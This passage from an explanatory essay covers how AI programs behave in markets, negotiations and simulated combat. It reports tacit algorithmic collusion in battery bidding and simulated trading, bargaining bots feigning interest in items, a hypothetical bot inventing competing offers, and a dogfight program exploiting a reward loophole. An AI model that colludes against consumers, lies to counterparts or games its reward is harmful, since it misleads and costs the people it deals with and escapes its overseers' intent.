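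In many cases the cheaper bid would have earned that battery's owner more but reduced the profits of rival owners who used the same software. The actual bids made sense only if the software gave those rivals' profits about as much weight as the owner's. Eschenbaum found this only where one supplier ran more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. He also tested 500 made-up groups of batteries with different suppliers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups.

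He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids would have stayed the same. The study shows whose profits the bids served, but not how the software came to bid that way. It may have learned to, or shared forecasts and settings may have been enough to produce those bids.

### Trading programs

No comparable field evidence supports the fear that trading programs will collude. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) uses a simulated market in which several traders receive private information about an asset's value. A trader who buys aggressively on good news pushes the price up and reduces everyone's profit, so the traders would earn more as a group if they all held back.

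Dou and colleagues replaced the traders with learning programs like those in the pricing experiment, and the programs learned to hold back in two ways.

When there was little random trading by others, the last price showed how aggressively the programs had traded. They kept trading cautiously if the price had moved only moderately in response to news, but if it had moved sharply, they all traded aggressively for a while, which works as a punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

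When random trading obscured that signal, the programs still avoided aggressive trades, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", in which errors that favour caution last longer than errors that favour aggression. If an aggressive trade earns $10 on average and a cautious one $8, a run of bad luck can push the program's estimate for the aggressive trade below $8. The program then stops making that trade, so it never collects the results that would correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, the program keeps making the trade and soon learns its real value.

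Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. That objection is reasonable, but the other investors in the simulation are worse off whatever the behavior is called. The stronger reason for caution is that nobody has shown this behavior in a real market, where firms use many kinds of software and change it often.

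### What the law reaches

American law can deal with some of this. Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. Under a judgment that a federal court approved in May 2026, RealPage must stop using competing landlords' private data when its software runs, but it may train the software on such data that is at least 12 months old. An independent monitor will check on the company for three years. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

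Other decisions have limited this approach. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not broken antitrust law just by separately choosing the same pricing software. California has since banned both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. New York prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that performs a "coordinating function".

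All these rules cover shared software or agreements between people, so two firms that buy different programs, share no data and still end up with high prices would be hard to prosecute. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a copy of each program and test it in a simulated market, which is impossible with a human manager. But the rematching results suggest that an authority testing each program against a standard opponent might see competitive prices, because the high prices appear only when the original pair plays together.

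### Bargaining programs

Deception in bargaining is closer to the deception in the earlier games. The usual example is the 2017 bots that feigned interest in items they did not want. *Deal or No Deal?*, by Mike Lewis and his colleagues at Facebook, describes how they were trained. The program first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations in which people divided up books, hats and balls. It then bargained against a copy of itself, and training reinforced whatever scored well. The researchers kept the copy fixed because the bots drifted away from normal English when both sides were learning.

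Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of feigned interest but do not give a rate. The bot may not have invented the tactic. People feign interest when they haggle, so the bot could have learned it from the human conversations, and the later training may only have made it more common. The items were imaginary, so nobody lost anything that mattered.

Companies now use negotiation software with real suppliers. Walmart tested a chatbot from Pactum on purchases such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain, which quotes the *Harvard Business Review*, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the roughly 100 small suppliers that Walmart invited. The deals took 11 days on average, saved Walmart 1.5% and gave it another 35 days to pay. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* later reported Pactum's claim that the chatbot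 had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved 3% on average.

On a $100,000 contract, the terms from the pilot would cost a supplier $1,500 and leave it waiting five weeks longer for its money. That could hurt a small firm, but it is ordinary hard bargaining, not evidence of deception. About 75% of suppliers said they preferred the chatbot to a person, and Pactum says 90% in one group called it their easiest negotiation ever. These figures come from Pactum or its customers, and they would not reveal a successful deception, because a misled supplier would not know it.

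Companies restrain these systems mainly by setting limits in advance. Pactum's *Capture savings* says that customers set rules and thresholds before launch, and that anything outside them goes to a person. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that at the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves each final agreement, while Walmart lets the software close some low-margin deals without approval. Maersk's system also got better prices from a supplier after more rounds of negotiation, so some of these programs do learn during use.

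Price limits would not stop a bot from lying, however. A bot could invent a competing offer to win a discount and still stay within every threshold its owner had set. To catch the lie, someone would have to compare the bot's statements with the facts, as Abdulhai and colleagues did in their simulated house sales.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

A strategy that wins in simulation can kill people when it is used in a physical contest. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning program, from Heron Systems, a small company, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

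Heron's program relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, firing while the two aircraft flew straight at each other. Air Force training rules forbid these attacks because the aircraft may collide. The simulation rewarded hits and did not enforce the rule, and a crash meant only a lost round. The program also received its opponent's exact position, which made difficult shots easier than they would be with real sensors.

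The head-on attack was not deceptive, but by the repair test it exploited a loophole if the task was to fly as pilots do in training. If the task was to win a real fight, it might be a legitimate tactic that people have good reasons not to practise.

DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI programs first controlled it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The training rules now had to apply because both aircraft had people in them. The teams built the rules into their requirements, tested each version in simulation before flying it, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the program off, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights.

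Nobody was hurt, and the flights show that developers can remove a dangerous tactic once they know about it. DARPA's announcement did not make clear whether training or a separate safety system kept the X-62A within the rules. The difference matters because a program that has learned from penalties to avoid head-on attacks may still avoid them if the safety system fails, but one that the system merely blocks will not.

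Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's program for the racing game *Gran Turismo*, is a better-documented case of the first approach. Peter Wurman and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2022. A racing program rewarded only for getting ahead has an incentive to push other cars off the track. The written rules of racing forbid this, but race officials must use their judgment to decide which driver was to blame for each collision.

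The developers could not define that judgment exactly, so they penalised things a computer could measure, such as rear-ending another car. The penalties needed careful tuning, because an agent that avoids contact too strongly will let everyone past. Sophy lost a team match against top human drivers in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, and won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. Competition alone had not produced sportsmanship, so Sony had to build it into the reward. A company that wanted an honest sales program would have to do roughly the same with honesty.

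### Poker research in defence

Poker programs are the clearest case of game research moving into a sensitive field. Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Noam Brown, founded two companies to apply the work, Strategic Machine for business and Strategy Robot for defence. *Wired* reported in January 2019 that Strategy Robot had won a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Sandholm would not discuss the details, but said the technology could help with war games and simulations used to explore military strategy.

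Brown and Sandholm disclosed in their Pluribus paper that the two companies hold exclusive licences to earlier game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory, and that this code makes up most of Pluribus. To reuse the code for a military problem, an analyst would have to describe the problem as a new game, and the code would then calculate a strategy.

If misleading the enemy helped in that game, the strategy would probably include it, just as the poker strategies include bluffs. Armies have long used feints, so this would not mean the software was working outside its intended purpose. A more likely danger is an error in the description of the game. If the payoffs left out the risk that a feint might start a war, the solver would recommend feints too often, and its calculations would look as precise as they would with correct payoffs.

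That danger is conjecture. The public record shows a contract, its maximum value and its general purpose, but not which problems the software has been used on, whether any commander has acted on its advice, or whether it has done any harm.
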